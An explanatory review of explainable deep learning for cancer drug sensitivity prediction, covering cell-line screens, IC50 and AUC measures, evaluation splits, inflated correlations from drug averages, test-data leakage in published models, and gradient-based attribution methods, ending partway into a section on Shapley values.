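# Explainable deep learning for cancer drug sensitivity prediction and the problem of personalised treatment

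## Measuring and predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs

Drug sensitivity prediction means estimating, from molecular measurements of a tumour, how strongly a particular cancer drug will act on it. Since about 2018, many research groups have done this with deep learning, which uses neural networks with several layers of adjustable weights. The networks learn from laboratory experiments on cancer cells, and they output a number without a reason for it. Explainable deep learning is meant to explain the prediction, usually by scoring how much each gene or each part of the drug molecule contributed to it (attribution). Researchers hope this work will lead to personalised treatment, in which a doctor chooses a drug for the patient's own tumour instead of the drug that works best on average for that diagnosis.

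Doctors mostly choose cancer drugs by the tissue where the tumour arose and a few genetic markers. In *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) attribute the unpredictable results of treatment to how much this leaves out. To work, a drug has to enter the cell, stay there and reach its target, and the cell has to need that target to survive. Two tumours of the same type can differ in any of these respects. Cells within a single tumour also differ, and the resistant ones survive treatment, so a tumour that shrank once may not shrink again.

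Mutations explain part of the difference in how tumours respond to a drug. MEK inhibitors, for example, block a protein in a chain of growth signals that mutations in the genes BRAF and NRAS switch on, so tumours with those mutations should be sensitive. Barretina, Caponigro and colleagues (2012), in *The Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia enables predictive modeling of anticancer drug sensitivity*, found both mutations among the four best predictors of response to one MEK inhibitor. But several sensitive samples had neither mutation, and some samples with a mutation were insensitive. Among the NRAS-mutant samples, sensitivity correlated with the activity of another gene, AHR.

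A gene expression profile records this kind of gene activity by listing the measured RNA level of each of roughly 19,000 protein-coding genes in a sample. RNA is the working copy that a cell makes of a gene, so its level roughly indicates how heavily the cell is using that gene. A list of mutations does not show heavy use of an intact gene. The best predictor that Barretina and colleagues found for response to the drug 17-AAG was expression of NQO1, a gene whose enzyme converts the drug into a more potent form.

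Most prediction models therefore start from expression. *Deep Learning Methods for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer* (Partin, Brettin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 deep learning models and found that about 90% of them used expression. *Discovering the anti-cancer potential of non-oncology drugs by systematic viability profiling* (Corsello, Nagari and colleagues, 2020) found that expression was by far the most predictive type of data. Iorio and colleagues, however, had reported that mutations predicted better within a single cancer type. Corsello and colleagues wonder whether the choice of drugs explains the discrepancy. Another possibility is that expression profiles reveal which tissue a sample came from, which helps a great deal when a model compares leukaemias with lung cancers but not when every sample is a lung cancer.

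### From a plate of cells to a number

Giving one patient two hundred drugs in turn to compare the results would be neither ethical nor feasible (Lenhof, Eckhart et al., 2024, *Trust me if you can*), so researchers use substitutes for patients. The most common is the cell line, a population of cancer cells that descends from one patient's tumour and that laboratories can grow and test repeatedly.

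A screen is an experiment that exposes many cell lines to many drugs. One of the largest is GDSC2, the second phase of the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer project, and the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Drug Sensitivity* documents its procedure. Staff first work out how densely to seed each cell line so that it is still growing when the test ends. They then put the cells into plates with 1,536 wells. After 24 hours a dispenser adds the drug, typically at seven concentrations, each about three times the one before, spanning a thousandfold range. After the plates have spent another 72 hours in the incubator, staff use a reagent called CellTiter-Glo to measure ATP, the molecule that living cells use to carry energy, and so estimate how many cells are alive. Wells that received only the drug's solvent set the level for 100% survival, and wells without cells set the level for zero.

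The table gives invented results for one drug on three cell lines, smoother than any real experiment would be.

| Dose (micromolar) | Survival, line A | Survival, line B | Survival, line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.032 | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 99% | 80% |
| 0.32 | 76% | 97% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| 3.2 | 24% | 76% | 61% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% | 60% |
| **IC50** | 1 | 10 | none |
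| **Area under the curve** | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The IC50 is the drug concentration that halves survival, so a lower value means a more sensitive cell line. It is 1 micromolar for line A and the highest dose for line B. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises survival across all the doses. It is the area beneath the survival curve, with dose on a logarithmic scale, divided by the area for a completely unaffected line. A lower AUC also means a more sensitive line.

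In line C, the drug starts to act at low doses, but survival levels off at about 60% and never falls to half. Line C is therefore the most resistant of the three by IC50 but more sensitive than line B by AUC. Real data contain such curves, and the reported IC50 depends on how a project fits them. Barretina and colleagues fitted a curve with a separate term for the drug's maximum effect, and they distinguished the IC50 from the EC50, the concentration that gives half of that maximum effect (0.1 micromolar for line C). Partin and colleagues define IC50 in a way that matches this EC50, so the term does not always mean the same thing. The Sanger fit describes each curve only by its position and steepness, with no term for a floor like line C's, so it can return an IC50 far above any tested dose. Bernett and colleagues discard IC50 values that fall more than a factor of ten outside the tested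 range.

Models usually learn to predict the natural logarithm of the IC50, which would be 0 for line A and 2.3 for line B. IC50 is a much more popular target than area, although Partin and colleagues cite tests in which models generalised better when they predicted area. Neither measure distinguishes killing cells from slowing their growth, because either effect could leave half the untreated amount of ATP after three days.

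### The main screens

The Sanger Institute and Massachusetts General Hospital started GDSC together in 2009. Its first phase, GDSC1, covers 970 cell lines and 403 compounds, and its second, GDSC2, covers 969 cell lines and 297 compounds. GDSC1 used different chemical readouts and a narrower, 256-fold range of doses, so the two datasets are not simply interchangeable.

The Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE), introduced by Barretina and colleagues, is a small drug screen, with 24 drugs tested on 479 cell lines. Its larger contribution was expression, mutation and gene-copy data for 947 lines, which other projects use, including the Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal (CTRP). The Broad Institute's *Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal* lists 481 compounds and 860 lines, while Bernett and colleagues count 545 compounds and 886 lines in the second version, CTRPv2, the largest public dataset of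 full dose-response curves they could find. *Topology‐Aware Deep Learning on Higher‐Order Structures for Drug Response Prediction*, which presents a new model, starts from nearly the same count but keeps only 821 lines after matching them with expression data.

For PRISM, Corsello and colleagues gave each cell line its own DNA barcode, grew the lines together in pools of 25, added a drug and measured five days later how much of each barcode remained. Pooling let them test 4,518 drugs, most of them for conditions other than cancer, on 578 lines. They first tested every drug at a single dose, then tested only the 1,448 that showed activity at a series of eight doses, so the data on most drugs are less detailed. DepMap's *Announcing the 24Q2 Release* (2024) describes an extension that added 1,522 compounds tested on 906 lines, again at one dose.

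Corsello and colleagues compared the PRISM, GDSC and CTRP screens on 84 compounds that all three had tested, using about 16,650 shared measurements. The correlation between each pair of screens was about 0.6. The researchers reasonably took this as reassurance that PRISM was as sound as the earlier screens. It also means that another good laboratory would only roughly reproduce the measurements used as correct answers in training a model.

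### Four hundred thousand curves, a few hundred examples

The roughly 400,000 dose-response curves in CTRPv2 all come from the same 886 cell lines and 545 compounds, so each line supplies about 450 curves and each compound more than 700. A large neural network trained on this dataset therefore has far fewer distinct cell lines and compounds to learn from than the number of curves might suggest.

Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when an analysis treats such related measurements as independent. Bernett and colleagues point to two problems this causes. First, developers build models with millions of adjustable weights, which can memorise the few cell lines and drugs in the data. Second, a statistical test that counts every drug and cell line pair as a separate observation will exaggerate the evidence that one model beats another. The relevant sample size is the number of cell lines when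 predicting for a new patient and the number of compounds when predicting for a new molecule.

Expression data make the shortage worse, since each cell line comes with thousands of measurements. When genes far outnumber samples and many genes rise and fall together, quite different sets of genes can fit the same responses about equally well. This complicates any later attempt to identify which genes a model relied on.

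### How the models work

The simplest approach is to train a separate model for each drug. A model for erlotinib, for example, predicts a sample's response to erlotinib from its expression profile. Such a model needs no information about the drug, but it learns from at most a few hundred examples and cannot make predictions for drugs outside the screen.

The usual deep learning design uses one network with two branches to cover all the drugs. One branch condenses the thousands of values in the expression profile, layer by layer, into a much shorter list of numbers. The other does the same for a description of the drug. The network then joins the two lists and passes them through further layers to produce a single number, the predicted response. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the measured response and adjusts the weights throughout the network to reduce the error.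 DeepDSC, a model in the review by Partin and colleagues, compresses about 20,000 expression values to 500 before joining them to the drug's description. In PaccMann, another model in the review, the drug branch by contrast also receives information about the genes, so the two branches are not fully separate before they join.

The drug branch needs the molecule in numerical form, and there are several common encodings.

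- **Identity label.** Each drug gets its own slot in a list, with a 1 in that slot and 0 elsewhere. The label carries no chemistry, so a model that uses it can't say anything about a drug it has never met.
- **Fingerprint.** A list of typically 512 to 2,048 ones and zeros records which small substructures the molecule contains. The popular Morgan fingerprint builds these from the neighbourhood of each atom.
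- **Text string.** The SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol is CCO, or equally OCC, since the writer may start from either end. A network built for text can process the string directly, or a pretrained chemical language model such as ChemBERTa can first turn it into a list of 768 numbers.
- **Molecular graph.** Atoms become nodes and bonds become links, each with properties attached, and a graph neural network passes information between neighbouring atoms.

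Graphs seem the most natural way to encode a drug, and the papers that use them generally report better results than their baselines. Partin and colleagues recommend graphs as a default for that reason, though they acknowledge that few of those papers carefully compared them with other encodings. The choice of encoding also limits what an explanation can refer to. A graph model can attribute a prediction to single atoms, which is impossible when drugs are encoded as identity labels because the labels contain no chemical information.

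### What the test withholds

Developers evaluate a model on data kept out of its training. In this field they can choose which data to keep out in several ways, each imitating a different use of the model.

With random pairs, the test set is a random sample of cell line and drug combinations. The training data usually include both the cell line and the drug, but not that combination. This reasonably approximates filling gaps in a half-finished screen, or advising on a tumour whose cells a laboratory has already tested with a few drugs. It is also the easiest test, and almost all the papers reviewed by Partin and colleagues report it.

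Leave-cell-line-out testing removes every measurement on the test lines from the training data. This test matters most for personalised treatment because it matches the situation of a new patient, whose tumour is new to the model and whose doctor is choosing among known drugs. A stricter version, leave-tissue-out, removes all lines from a tissue, so a model tested on lung lines can't have learned from other lung lines.

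Bernett and colleagues consider leave-tissue-out the right test for repurposing, where a drug that works in one cancer is a candidate for another. Partin and colleagues had considered random splits of drug and cell line pairs suitable for part of that task. The stricter view seems right because, under a random split, a model tested on a drug in one lung line has probably trained on the same drug in dozens of other lung lines. A drug new to lung cancer would have no such data.

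Leave-drug-out testing removes every measurement of the test drugs from the training set, to imitate predicting responses to newly designed molecules. It can still overestimate a model's accuracy, because screens contain families of near-identical compounds, and the training set may include a close relative of a test drug.

### Which patient, and which drug

Personalised treatment involves two choices. Someone planning a trial of a new drug wants to know which patients will respond to it, while a doctor treating a patient wants to know which drug to give.

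To identify which patients a drug might suit, one compares how different samples respond to that drug. IC50 values are adequate for this because they are comparable when the drug is the same. The Sanger data include a score for this purpose, which measures how far a cell line's log IC50 is from the average for that drug. The corresponding test of a model is the per-drug correlation between predicted and measured responses across samples.

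Choosing the drug for a patient is harder, because it means comparing IC50 values across drugs. Suppose drug X halves survival at 0.01 micromolar in nearly every cell line, including this patient's cells. Drug Y usually needs 10 micromolar to do the same, but only 1 in this patient's cells. X's IC50 is still a hundred times lower, but Y works unusually well on this tumour relative to its usual performance. Neither comparison shows which drug is better for the patient, because doctors give the two drugs at different doses and the body tolerates them differently. Bernett and colleagues stress that IC50 values are not directly comparable between drugs and that the survival of cancer cells in a dish does not measure harm to healthy tissue. Even a perfect prediction of IC50 would not be enough to recommend a treatment.

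A model can also appear accurate without personalising anything. One that only adds each drug's average potency to each cell line's average sensitivity would rank the drugs in the same order for every patient, and the patients in the same order for every drug. It would miss the differential response, which is what remains after subtracting both averages and is the only part that can lead a model to recommend different drugs for different patients.

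### Why anyone wants an explanation

One reason to explain a model's predictions is to catch errors. Barretina and colleagues trained a classifier on all their cell lines to predict response to a MEK inhibitor. It did worse on melanoma lines than a classifier trained only on melanoma, because cancer type had confounded its predictions. If the top-scoring genes in such a model only marked tissue type, a developer would have a warning before any new data came in. For this use, the explanation has to describe the model accurately, and it is most valuable when the model's biology is wrong.

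Researchers who want new biology also need to check that the explanation holds in living cells. Corsello and colleagues found that disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, tended to kill cell lines with low expression of metallothioneins, proteins that bind metals. The link was plausible because disulfiram depends on copper to kill cells. To test this link, which came from a statistical model, they took a resistant brain tumour line with high metallothionein levels and knocked out the gene that switches metallothioneins on. The cells became more sensitive to disulfiram, and a chemical that captures copper cancelled the effect.

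Doctors have to justify their treatment decisions. Lenhof and colleagues argue that a doctor should be able to trace why a system recommends a drug, and should also know how reliable that particular recommendation is, so that they can reject it. An explanation covers only the first need, because a prediction can have a clear explanation and still be very uncertain. Of the 36 papers they surveyed, 22 dealt with interpretability, mostly without defining it, and two dealt with the reliability of individual predictions.

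## How much the models learn beyond average drug effects

An explanation can only show what a model has learned, so before looking at which genes drive a prediction it helps to know how much of the prediction depends on the tumour at all. To find out, one can split each measured response (usually the natural logarithm of the IC50) into three parts:

response = a(drug) + b(cell line) + g(drug, cell line)

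Here a is the drug's average over all cell lines. The term b is the cell line's general sensitivity, which is the difference between its average over all drugs and the average of the whole screen. The remainder, g, is the differential response, which in real data also contains measurement error.

Since a is the same for every patient, it can be taken from a table of past results without any model. Only b and g depend on the patient's tumour. A low b means that the tumour is unusually sensitive to drugs in general, which helps to predict who will respond, but of these two terms only g can make one drug a better choice than another.

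In the invented example below, three drugs have average ln IC50 values of −3, 0 and 3, or roughly 0.05, 1 and 20 micromolar. Each of the two cell lines has a value 0.5 above or below each drug's average.

| Drug | Average ln IC50 | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Q | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| R | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The differences between the drugs give a variance of 6, and the deviations add 0.25. A model that predicts each drug's average for both lines therefore explains 6/6.25, or 96%, of the variance, and its predictions correlate with the measurements at 0.98. But it predicts the same value for both lines, so it can't rank them for any drug. Adding each line's average raises the explained share to 96.4%. The model now ranks line 1 as more sensitive to all three drugs, which is wrong for drug Q, and the information needed to correct that mistake is in the remaining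 3.6% of the variance.

### High correlations from drug averages

Real screens resemble the example. Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, reports that the drug averages in GDSC2 run from −5.2 to 10.3 on the ln IC50 scale, while responses to a single drug typically vary by only about 1.5 around its average. Heo writes the overall correlation between predictions and measurements as approximately a weighted sum:

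overall r ≈ w₁ × (r between drug averages) + w₂ × (r within drugs)

The weights depend on how much of the spread lies between drugs and how much within them. In the example above, the model that predicts drug averages has a correlation of 1 between drugs and 0 within them. The weight w₁ is 0.98, so its overall correlation is also 0.98.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern in pooled data weakens, vanishes or reverses within the groups that make up the pool, which here are the drugs. Bernett and colleagues found a clear case when they tested DIPK, a published deep learning model, on random pairs of drugs and cell lines. Its overall correlation was 0.91, but its per-drug correlation was 0.56.

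Codicè, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *The specification game*, showed that a model can easily score well overall by predicting only drug averages. They took 172,114 IC50 values from GDSC, covering 948 cell lines and 223 drugs, and withheld a random tenth of the lines, repeating this 40 times. One version of their own model received no molecular data about the cell lines, so it could not tell new lines apart. Its overall correlation was still 0.85, similar to that of the two published deep models they tested. Using each drug's average from the training data as the prediction also gave 0.85, but both methods had zero correlation within individual drugs.

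The model then received expression and protein data. The overall correlation, which is the usual measure, rose only to 0.87, but the per-drug correlation rose from 0 to 0.33, which shows that the model had learned something about the cell lines.

A high correlation across drugs within a single cell line can also come from average drug effects alone, even though this measure sounds like what a doctor choosing a treatment would want. Potent drugs are potent in nearly every cell line, and the drug averages alone reached about 0.88 on this measure.

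The per-drug correlation is better because it removes each drug's average effect, but it still includes each cell line's average sensitivity. When Codicè and colleagues withheld drugs instead of cell lines from training, predicting each line's average sensitivity gave a per-drug correlation of about 0.50. In Heo's data, a similar predictor reached 0.645. Neither predictor could recommend different drugs for different patients. A model may therefore reach a respectable per-drug correlation without predicting any differential response, especially if the cell lines were included in its training data.

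### What remains after the averages

Bernett and colleagues built DrEval, a software pipeline that runs different models through the same tests, partly to measure how well they predict once average effects are removed. They included three published models. SRMF fills in a table of drug responses by matrix factorisation, which describes each drug and each cell line with a few hidden numbers. SuperFELTR trains a separate network for each drug on several kinds of molecular data. DIPK is a large network that combines gene expression, information about gene interactions and an encoding of the drug as a graph. The researchers compared these with several ordinary neural networks, standard methods such as linear regression and random forests, and a series of naive predictors that use only averages. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts samples by a sequence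 of thresholds on the inputs.

They divided the CTRPv2 data into ten parts and tested every model on each part after training it on the other nine. They also tuned the settings of every model, including the simple ones. Papers that introduce a new model often don't tune the models they compare it with.

The naive predictors gave these results on random pairs. R² is the share of the variance in ln IC50 that a predictor explains.

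| Average used as the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| All responses | 0.000 |
| The tissue | 0.025 |
| The cell line | 0.060 |
| The drug | 0.675 |
| The drug and the cell line together | 0.736 |

In this screen, a accounts for about two thirds of the variance and b for about 6%. The remaining 26% is g and measurement error. About half of the models that Bernett and colleagues tested did not significantly outperform the predictor in the last row. DIPK did better on this test. Its correlation of 0.91 means that it explained at most 83% of the variance, which includes roughly a third of what the averages left unexplained. But it had trained on other responses from the same cell lines, and a doctor would not have such data for a new patient.

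The leave-cell-line-out test is closer to that doctor's situation. Bernett and colleagues subtracted the averages from the predictions and the measurements, then recalculated R². The random forest explained 19% of the remaining variance and DIPK explained 11%. No model beat the tuned random forest.

Even the 19% may overstate how much the random forest could help in choosing a drug. Bernett and colleagues describe the remainder as differential response, but a new cell line has no earlier measurements from which to calculate its average. Their formula uses the average of the whole screen instead, so it removes the drug's average effect but not the cell line's general sensitivity. Some of the 19% could therefore come from recognising tumours that are sensitive to drugs in general.

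No model could explain all of the remainder, because part of it is measurement error. Heo compared nine drugs that both phases of GDSC had tested and found an average per-drug correlation of 0.754 between the phases, with single drugs ranging from 0.57 to 0.93. Heo treats this as the ceiling for a model, but a perfect model could score somewhat higher, because its predictions would not contain the errors of a second laboratory run. Nine drugs from another screen are weak evidence about CTRPv2, but they suggest that most of the variation within a drug is reproducible, so noise alone is unlikely to account for the unexplained 81%.

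### New tissues and new drugs

When Bernett and colleagues withheld whole tissues from training, the ordinary scores hardly changed, because drug averages dominate them. With those averages subtracted, the random forest's correlation fell from 0.43 on new cell lines to 0.29 on lines from new tissues, and every model explained less than 8% of the remaining variance. This is probably because the models had partly learned to recognise tissues. If so, some genes that an explanation ranks highly will be tissue markers, even in a model that predicts new lines from familiar tissues fairly well.

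On new drugs, R² was close to zero and no model significantly outperformed any other. The training data contain only a few hundred molecules, which is very little data for learning how chemical structure affects a cell. *Monotherapy cancer drug-blind response prediction is limited to intraclass generalization* (Herbert, Chia and colleagues, 2026) found that models transfer to new drugs only within classes represented in their training data. Heo found that no drug encoding meaningfully improved the ranking of cell lines.

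Codicè and colleagues found a shortcut in this test. They predicted that each new drug's IC50 would equal the highest dose at which the laboratory had tested it, ignoring the molecule and the cells. The overall correlation was 0.61, higher than that of any model without access to the dose. Laboratories choose dose ranges from what they already know about a drug, so the range is a rough estimate of potency. In GDSC, 62% of the IC50 values are also extrapolated beyond the highest tested dose.

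For this reason, the researchers recommend predicting the area under the curve, which accounts for the tested range. This reduces the differences between drugs but does not remove them, so the researchers still calculate correlations separately within drugs and within cell lines. They call the general problem specification gaming, a term from reinforcement learning for when a system meets the stated criteria without achieving their purpose.

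### Which inputs the models need

An ablation removes or scrambles part of a model's input to test whether its accuracy falls. Bernett and colleagues shuffled one type of data at a time, so that each cell line received, for example, another line's expression profile, and then retrained the model from scratch. They did this for DIPK and a random forest that used expression, mutations, gene copy numbers and methylation (chemical marks on DNA that affect gene activity).

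Gene expression provided most of the predictive information on random pairs and on new cell lines. Shuffling the other molecular data made little difference to the random forest, and DIPK's gene-interaction component did not improve its accuracy. A random forest that used protein measurements instead of gene expression performed about as well, so expression is not uniquely informative.

The result for drug encodings is harder to interpret. Shuffling them reduced performance most on new drugs, where the models already performed poorly. For random pairs, the paper's results section describes drug and expression data as equally important, while its discussion limits the effect of shuffled fingerprints to new drugs. A shuffled encoding may still identify the drug. If a drug always has the same wrong fingerprint, a network can learn that drug's average effect from it, and so depend heavily on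 its drug input without having learned any chemistry.

These experiments test what a model needs to predict well, which differs slightly from what an attribution measures. A trained network may give weight to mutation data, and its attribution scores will then include mutations, even though an equally accurate network could do without that data.

### Other laboratories and patients' cells

A model that has learned biology should still work when another laboratory repeats the experiment. Bernett and colleagues tested the CTRPv2-trained models on unseen cell lines from other screens. Accuracy fell considerably on CCLE and the older CTRPv1, even though the molecular data came from the same source as in training and only the drug tests differed. It fell further on the two GDSC screens, for which the researchers had to use expression data from microarrays, an older technology that gives values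 on a different scale.

Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Community Drug Response Prediction Models*, reached a similar conclusion with mostly different models. They trained and tested five deep models and one tree-based model across five screens, after refitting all the dose-response curves the same way. They chose only models whose code they could run and whose main published results they could reproduce, so badly documented software does not explain the outcome. Performance dropped substantially on screens the models had not been trained on. No model was consistently best, and CTRPv2 was the most useful screen to train on.

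The drop is probably somewhat larger than the difference between laboratories alone would cause, because Partin and colleagues split the data at random within each screen. This is the easiest test, so it gives a high starting point.

Bernett and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of cells closer to patients. BeatAML2 contains fresh cells from people with acute myeloid leukaemia, and PDX_Bruna contains cells from patients' breast tumours grown in mice. Both datasets record how cells reacted to drugs outside the body, not whether anyone's treatment worked. The models did even worse on these datasets than on the other cell-line screens, although some outperformed the naive averages on the breast tumours.

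These tests applied models trained on cell lines to patients' cells without retraining them on patient material. They show that such models can't be transferred directly, but not whether some adaptation would help.

### Leakage from the test data

Test data was often used in model development, although the evaluations so far assume it was not. In 2026, Asiaee and colleagues audited 32 published methods and confirmed leakage, the use of test information during training, in 23 of them. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (Strauch, Azinfar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports more than 3,000 citations for those 23 methods.

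A common mistake is to select the most predictive genes using all the cell lines and only then set some lines aside for testing. Among thousands of genes, a few will match the test responses by chance, and this procedure is more likely to select them. The model then looks more accurate than it is, and explanations of its predictions may wrongly identify those genes as biologically important.

Another mistake is to watch the score on the test data during training and stop when it peaks. The team also counts papers that claim to predict for new cell lines or drugs but test on random pairs. Their tests don't match their claims, but the test answers may never have influenced the model. The figure of 23 therefore covers different kinds of faults, probably of very different sizes.

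PASO, a deep model, had a published correlation of 0.745 on new drugs, but its public code kept whichever version of the network scored highest on the test data. Heo found that this raised the overall correlation by 0.042 compared with a fair procedure, and that reporting the best of the ten test parts instead of their average added another 0.20. Together these almost exactly reproduce the published number. Choosing the version this way raised the per-drug correlation by only 0.004, so it made the model look better at predicting potency but hardly any better at ranking cell lines. Heo found the same practice in the code of two other well-known models, DeepCDR and DrugCell. DrugCell is a visible neural network, with units laid out to match known parts of the cell.

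Strauch and colleagues avoided leakage by repeating gene selection inside each training set. They compared two linear models, one of which allowed a gene's weight to differ between tissues. This more flexible model had a lower error for 92.5% of 265 drugs, but the average reduction was about 5%.

### Could better models change the picture?

DrEval covers only three models from the literature, which Bernett and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Many others exist only as code that outsiders struggle to run. DrEval includes no transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The researchers also tuned the models by grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list of settings. This works for a random forest but covers only a small part of the options for a large network, and they accept that it may have disadvantaged the deep models.

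*Paper published in Nature Communications*, BIONETS's announcement of the study, makes a stronger claim. It counts over 100 papers on such models in 2025 and concludes that rigorous evaluation found "none that actually works". Tests of three published models are not enough to judge the whole field. It is safer to conclude that a high score on the usual measures gives little reason to believe that a model works.

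Pre-trained models, often called foundation models, are the obvious candidates for doing better. They learn general patterns from large unlabelled datasets, such as single-cell expression profiles, and developers then adapt them to a task with few examples, which could ease the shortage of cell lines. The review *Foundation models and deep learning for cancer drug response prediction* (2026) starts from the view that deep learning has already improved significantly on older methods, which is hard to reconcile with the DrEval results on new cell lines.

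Recent papers mostly report measures that drug averages inflate. *scLong* (2026) tests a billion-parameter cell model on drug response, using 95% of 107,446 drug and cell line pairs for training and 5% for testing. With only 561 lines and 238 drugs, nearly every line and drug in the test set must also occur in training. *scpFormer* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.921 for a model pre-trained on protein data, against 0.888 for scFoundation, which uses gene expression. DIPK had a correlation of 0.91 on random pairs but only 0.56 per drug, so scpFormer's per-drug correlation could also be much lower than 0.921. *scpFormer* also reports lower errors for most individual drugs, which is better evidence of a real gain. However, the comparison is with another pre-trained model, so it doesn't show how either would perform against a random forest.

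*TRACER* (2026) uses a more demanding test, predicting how new cell lines respond to known drugs. Its model reached a correlation of 0.51 on standardised responses, higher than five earlier models. If the responses were standardised within each drug, this removed each drug's average effect, and the result is the same kind of measure as the random forest's 0.43 in DrEval. The data differ, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which model is better.

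A simple model's lead may also depend on how errors are weighted. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (Bisht and Agarwal, 2026) studied a neighbouring task, predicting how gene expression in one leukaemia cell line changes after treatment with an unfamiliar compound. Under one weighting, a linear model based on chemical fingerprints performed best. Under the official weighting of a prediction contest, which emphasises the genes that each compound actually affects, deep models came first and the same linear model was the worst of those that used chemistry, though the margins were small (an error of 0.498 for the best deep model against 0.513). This reweighting does not carry over to drug screens, which have only one response for each pair of drug and cell line. Still, a drug sensitivity model could be mediocre on average and good for the few drugs where tumours' responses differ most.

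Heo's results suggest that cell lines differ in their response to some drug classes in consistent ways that a model can learn. A linear model trained on all the drugs in GDSC2 had an average per-drug correlation of 0.425 for seven drugs that block EGFR, a growth-signal receptor. When Heo trained only on other EGFR inhibitors, the correlation rose to 0.799. For 11 drugs that act on the growth-signal chain containing BRAF and MEK, it rose from 0.427 to 0.723, while drugs that affect programmed cell death showed no improvement. Heo's explanation is that training on every kind of drug at once favours signs of general fragility, which apply to all of them, and obscures features that matter for only one class. The test withheld the drug but not the cell lines, so the model had already learned how those same lines responded to closely related drugs, information it would not have for a new patient's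 tumour.

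## How attribution methods divide a prediction among its inputs

Suppose a model predicts that a drug has a ln IC50 of −1 in one tumour and +1 in an average tumour. Attribution divides this difference of −2 among the genes. One gene might receive −1.5, another −0.8, and all the others together +0.3. Genes with negative scores moved the prediction towards sensitivity.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature. For any model f, input x and baseline input x′, the number φᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction f(x) relative to the baseline. The definition includes a baseline because when people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause.

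The definition leaves open what counts as a contribution, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that researchers haven't agreed on an answer. Each method computes a mathematical property of the model, such as how steeply its output rises with a gene's input value, and calling that property "importance" requires a separate argument.

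Many methods do share one requirement, called completeness. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline input:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. In the example above, −1.5 is one gene's share of a total of −2, and on its own it would divide the predicted IC50 by about 4.5. But completeness is a weak requirement, because a method that assigned the whole −2 to the alphabetically first gene would also satisfy it.

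### Gradient times input

In a linear model the division is obvious. If f = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, a gene's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). A deep network has no single weight for a gene. It does have a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that gene's value rises slightly and the others stay the same. Gradient times input uses this rate as if it were a weight:

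φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The computer runs the network forward once to make the prediction and backward once to get the gradients for all 19,000 genes, so the method needs about as little computation as any attribution method could.

The gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. For example, f = x₁·x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, or 3, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, or 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives both features a score of 6, so each receives credit for the entire product. The scores add up to 12, but the prediction is only 6 higher than at (0, 0), which breaks completeness.

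Gradient times input can also miss a feature almost completely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f = 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, but it is nearly flat at x = 1, so gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0.034. A gene's effect could easily level off in the same way. Once a cell has plenty of a pump that expels the drug, more of it may hardly matter, even if the pump is the reason the cell survives.

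### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and all the features move together in a straight line.

For f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the line, and x₁ changes by 2, so its score is 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its score is also 3. The scores sum to 6, as completeness requires.

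If the baseline is (1, 1) instead, the line runs through the points (1 + α, 1 + 2α). x₁ moves by 1 and its gradient averages 2, while x₂ moves by 2 and its gradient averages 1.5. The scores are therefore 2 and 3, and their sum is 5, which is the prediction of 6 minus the baseline prediction of 1. The two features no longer score equally, although the model, input and method are unchanged, because the scores now explain why the output is 6 instead of 1 rather than 6 instead of 0.

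The computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a built-in check, because if the scores don't add up to the correct total, the sum needs more points. At 100 points each, explaining all of the roughly 400,000 curves in CTRPv2 would take about 40 million backward passes.

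A curved path from the baseline to the input would also give complete scores, but different ones. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and values.

A gene whose expression is far from the baseline can receive a large score even if the model responds to it only moderately, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Connell, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning chemical sensitivity reveals mechanisms of cellular response*, applied integrated gradients to ChemProbe, their drug response network, and found that the scores correlated with the expression values. A ranking of genes by score may therefore partly reflect which genes have unusual expression in that sample.

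### Shapley values and SHAP

The more direct method of removing a gene and measuring how much the prediction changes fails when another gene can stand in for it. If f = max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the prediction at 1, so each gene scores zero, even though removing both lowers the prediction to 0.

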